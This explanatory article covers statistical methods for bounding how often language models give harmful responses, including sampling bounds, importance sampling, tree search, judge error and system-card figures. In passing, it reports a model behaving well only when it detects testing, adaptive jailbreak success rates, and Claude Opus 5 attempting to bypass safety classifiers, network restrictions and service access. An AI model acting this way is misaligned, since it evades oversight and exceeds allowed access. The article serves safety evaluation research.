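A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval also gives a lower bound, and splits η between the two ends. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give an estimated rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues use this example to show how uncertain their own counts are, though their paper misprints the upper end as 0.018%.

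The result holds only for the settings used in the test. One such setting is temperature, and raising it makes the model choose improbable tokens more often. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled responses to one prompt and found no harmful ones at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. The instructions that a service gives the model also matter. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety instructions on Anthropic's own chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

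### Three million responses to 313 prompts

Angell and colleagues drew about three million responses from each of their five models, the number needed to check a limit of one in a million. But they drew 10,000 responses to each of only 313 prompts, so the samples can't show that a model meets that limit over all prompts. They can bound the harm probability for each of the 313. If a prompt produced no harmful response in 10,000 tries, its harm probability is at most 0.03% at 95% confidence, or 0.087% if the bounds have to hold for all 313 prompts at once.

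Llama-3.1-8B's jump from 1.6% to 74.0% of requests with at least one harmful answer was not unusual. Three of the other models showed similar increases between a single answer and 10,000:

- Llama-3.2-1B rose from 16.6% to 99.5%.
- Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.6% to 63.9%.
- Phi-4 rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

Sampling more responses also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in samples of up to about 1,000 responses per request, but to more requests in larger samples.

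### Estimating rare harm by reweighting

Importance sampling, which Zhao and colleagues used for training, can also measure harm. The tester again draws responses from a distribution q that produces harm more often, but the weighted labels now estimate the harm probability itself instead of its gradient:

p(x) = E[(π(y|x) / q(y|x)) · h(x,y)], with y drawn from q.

Suppose a model responds harmfully to a prompt once in 10,000 tries, and q does so half of the time. If q makes every harmful response 5,000 times as likely as the model does, each one gets a weight of 1/5,000. Among 500 responses from q, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is

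250 × (1/5,000) / 500 = 1 in 10,000.

In this ideal case, importance sampling is as accurate as ordinary sampling with 10,000 times as many responses. The saving is much smaller in practice because the weights vary from one response to the next. Angell and colleagues drew from a modified version of each model that was more prone to harm, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling. Five hundred responses were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. They also measured how often two models flattered users or made up facts, and the method's advantage was larger for the rarer behavior. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

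As in training, the greatest danger is that q misses a kind of harm. Suppose the model writes malware in 0.009% of its responses and phishing emails in 0.001%, while q writes malware in 0.01% and phishing emails in 50%. A sample of 500 responses from q contains no malware 95% of the time. The estimate is then about 0.001%, a tenth of the true value, and it looks precise because it is based on hundreds of similar phishing emails. If the sample contains one piece of malware, that response has a weight of 0.9 and raises the estimate to about 0.18%, 18 times the true value.

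A standard precaution is to draw half of the responses from the original model. No weight can then exceed 2, so even a badly chosen q requires at most about twice as many responses as ordinary sampling, although this doesn't make the malware any easier to find.

Very small estimates are also hard to check. Angell and colleagues compared their results with 10,000 ordinary responses per prompt and left out prompts that produced no harmful ones. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion. At that rate, a tester would need 200 billion ordinary responses, on average, to see one that was harmful.

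Wu and Hilton had earlier studied rare prompts instead of rare responses. Their small models always chose the most probable next token, so only the prompt was random, and they drew it from eight artificial distributions. They estimated the probability that a model would produce a particular token. To check the estimates, they used more than four billion samples to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling did best, but it requires a formula for how likely each prompt is, and nobody has one for real traffic. They suggest using another language model to generate the prompts.

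Importance sampling also has to find examples of the rare output. Wu and Hilton describe a model that returns a cryptographic hash, which is a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. This is one reason they want methods that estimate risk from the model's internal activations.

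### Adding up the harmful responses that a search finds

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the harm probability p(x) for a single prompt x. They treat the possible responses as a tree, in which each branch adds a token and each complete path is one response. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, which the software can read directly. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful responses would give p(x) exactly, but with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10^640 responses of 128 tokens, too many to check individually.

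Their algorithm uses the model's internal activations to explore only the branches that look most likely to lead to harm, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. If it finds three with probabilities of 4, 2 and 1 in ten million, p(x) is at least 7 in ten million. Any harmful responses it misses would only increase the total, so the bound is sound, meaning that it is never above p(x), however poorly the search worked. Unlike a Clopper–Pearson bound, it has no confidence failure η, because it doesn't depend on a random sample.

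In experiments with three small models, each method could generate about 1,000 tokens per prompt. Ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, so its intervals ran from zero to upper ends between 3.8% and 28%. The tree search usually gave a positive lower bound, at most 1.3 in a million and often many orders of magnitude smaller. The comparison disadvantages sampling, because intervals that wide imply only about 11 to 95 responses. A few thousand more responses would have lowered the upper ends a great deal, but finding a one-in-a-million response by ordinary sampling takes about a million tries.

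A lower bound on the probability of harm can prove that a model breaks a limit but not that it meets one. If the limit for a prompt is one in a million, a lower bound of 1.3 in a million proves that the model breaks it. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the same bound is consistent with a harm probability of 1.3 in a million or of 50%, because the unexplored branches could be harmless or harmful. For the search to prove that the model meets this limit, it would have to find harmless responses with a total probability of 99.99%, which is infeasible when a model can phrase an answer in countless ways.

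Nazeri and colleagues write that the harmful responses they found show that one model cannot be certified as safe. This is true only for limits below their bound, since a language model gives nearly every text some probability. The bound also depends on the judge. Their method assumes that once the beginning of a response is harmful, the rest cannot make it harmless. In three of the four experiments, the judge was a list of three terms, and any response that contained one of them counted as harmful, even if it named the term only to warn against it.

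### Training with the final test in mind

If a model fails its final test, the developer may have wasted an expensive training run. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore train the model to pass with a margin. Their method, HC-RLHF, starts from the expected-cost constraint in *Safe RLHF* and makes it deliberately pessimistic:

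average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ limit.

The factor K is larger when the training batches or the final test are small, because their averages are then less reliable.

After training, the method scores responses to N prompts that it has set aside, and calculates an upper bound on the average cost with Student's t-test:

average cost + t × standard deviation / √N.

The factor t depends on η and N, and is about 1.28 when η is 10% and N is large. If the bound is above the limit, HC-RLHF returns no model. This rule keeps the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit to at most η.

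In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and an η of 10%, every model passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a larger set of prompts. By the Clopper–Pearson method, zero failures in 30 independent trials support a failure rate of at most 9.5%, just under η, but these trials all resampled the same data, so they weren't fully independent. With Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers tried five limits between 0 and −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

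HC-RLHF's high-confidence guarantee covers the average cost, not how often responses are harmful. Policy B scores +0.5 on 30% of its responses and −1 on the rest, so its average cost is −0.55. With 4,000 test responses, the upper bound on that average is about −0.54. The policy would pass a limit of zero practically every time, so HC-RLHF could certify it even though 30% of its responses are harmful.

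A score of zero also has no fixed meaning, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons between responses, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues had used. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the comparisons unchanged but could make a passing model fail.

The t-test assumes that the average of the test scores follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for rare, severe harm. Suppose a policy scores +2,000 on 0.1% of its responses and −1 on the rest. Its true average is about +1, above a limit of zero. But 37% of the time, a test of 1,000 responses contains no harmful ones, so every score is −1 and the policy passes. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't require a bell curve if the scores have a known minimum and maximum.

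A developer could keep the pessimistic training but replace the t-test with a count of harmful responses and a Clopper–Pearson bound, so that the test checks the chance constraint itself.

### When the judge makes mistakes

All of these counts assume that the judge labels responses correctly. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.01%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it flags 90% of harmful responses, and a specificity of 99.9%, which means that it passes 99.9% of harmless ones. In a million responses, this gives:

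| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful responses | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 harmless responses | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The judge flags about 0.11% of the responses, eleven times the true harm rate, and only about 8% of the flagged responses are harmful. With this judge, no system could pass the zero-failure test for a limit of 1 in 10,000, because even a system that never responded harmfully would get about 30 flags in 29,956 tests.

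The tester could try to subtract the false alarms:

p = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

With the correct values, this gives 0.01%. But if the true false-alarm rate is 0.1%, a tester who believes it is 0.09% would get an estimate of 0.02%, and one who believes it is 0.11% would get about zero. To reduce the standard error of the false-alarm rate to a tenth of the harm rate, the tester would have to run the judge on about ten million responses already known to be harmless.

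Having people review the flagged responses takes far less work. In a test of about 33,300 responses, they would have to read only about 36. If they find no real harm in those and the judge's sensitivity is at least 90%, the test supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that the probability of harm is below 1 in 10,000. The test needs 11% more responses than it would with a perfect judge, to allow for harm that the judge misses.

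The judge's sensitivity needs its own test. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the attacks that a judge misses. If a judge misses 5 of 100 known harmful responses, its miss rate is at most 10.2% at 95% confidence, so its sensitivity is at least 89.8%. Since either test could be wrong, the confidence that both bounds hold is only 90%.

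The known examples must also resemble the harm that the system produces. A judge might catch 90% of crude instructions for fraud but miss every piece of subtly flawed medical advice. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable model with harmful aims could produce harm that the judge does not detect.

### When the prompts change

Testing a model on one distribution of prompts doesn't show how it behaves on another. *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, therefore states each requirement for a specified distribution. For example, a requirement might be a 99% chance of a safe response to prompts designed to elicit harm.

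A developer can allow for changes in the mix of prompts by testing to a stricter limit. If no prompt becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the test, the pooled harm rate can rise at most tenfold. A system tested to a limit of 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 harmless responses, would then stay within 1 in 10,000.

This doesn't help with prompts that never occurred in the test traffic. Angell and colleagues tried to forecast the risk on new prompts from the share F(t) of tested prompts whose harm probability is at most t. If the new prompts come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of n exceeds t is

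1 − F(t)ⁿ.

If one prompt in 1,000 has a harm probability above the level t, a batch of 1,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of containing at least one such prompt. The researchers estimated the harm probabilities of 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests and used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the rest, quite accurately. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most of the "new" prompts were rewordings of requests that also appeared in the 30%. Requests on an unfamiliar subject would be a harder test.

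An attacker doesn't have to draw prompts from any distribution and can send the worst one they find every time. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports results for attackers who adapted to the responses of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. They succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The gap between 63.0% and 99% suggests that some targets are much harder to attack than others, but the single-attempt rate still greatly understates how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

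A tester can measure the risk from repeated attempts by counting whole attacks instead of single prompts. If 299 independent attackers each make 100 attempts and none succeeds, the chance that a similar attacker succeeds within 100 attempts is at most 1%, at 95% confidence. The result doesn't cover attackers who are more skilled than those tested or who learn a new technique after the test.

The model might also behave differently in a test. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that looks for signs that it is in training and behaves well only when it finds them. They suggest testing such a model on a distribution so broad that every prompt it could receive in use has at least some small probability. The chance of harm under that distribution might be far too small for ordinary sampling to detect, which is why they study rare outputs.

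### What published test results can support

AI companies publish some harm rates in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that violate the company's rules. The harm rate was 2.16%, and a measured rate that high can't show that the probability of harm on such requests is below 1%, however many requests were tested.

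The upper bound gets closer to 2.16% as the number of tests grows. With 5,000 tests, it would be about 2.5% at 95% confidence. Even if none of 5,000 tests produced a harmful response, the upper bound would still be 0.06%, which is six times 1 in 10,000.

The rate in ordinary traffic could be much lower, because most users don't send requests like the test prompts. If one request in 1,000 resembled them and the model responded harmlessly to all others, the pooled harm rate would be about 1 in 46,000. That would satisfy a pooled limit of 1 in 10,000, but people who send harmful requests would still get a harmful response about 2% of the time.

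System cards sometimes also give a margin of error. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for an earlier model, reported a harmless rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points. Such a margin covers only sampling variation, not errors by the judge or a change in the prompts.

According to the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic monitored the model's use within the company and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and a few to access services illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Whether this supports a limit of 1 in 10,000 depends on the number of completions. If there were nine such cases in 100,000 independent completions, the observed rate would be 0.009%, but the upper bound would be 0.016%, which is above the limit. The figure also includes only the attempts that the monitoring caught. And because an agent may need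 dozens of completions for one task, the share of tasks with such an attempt could be considerably higher.
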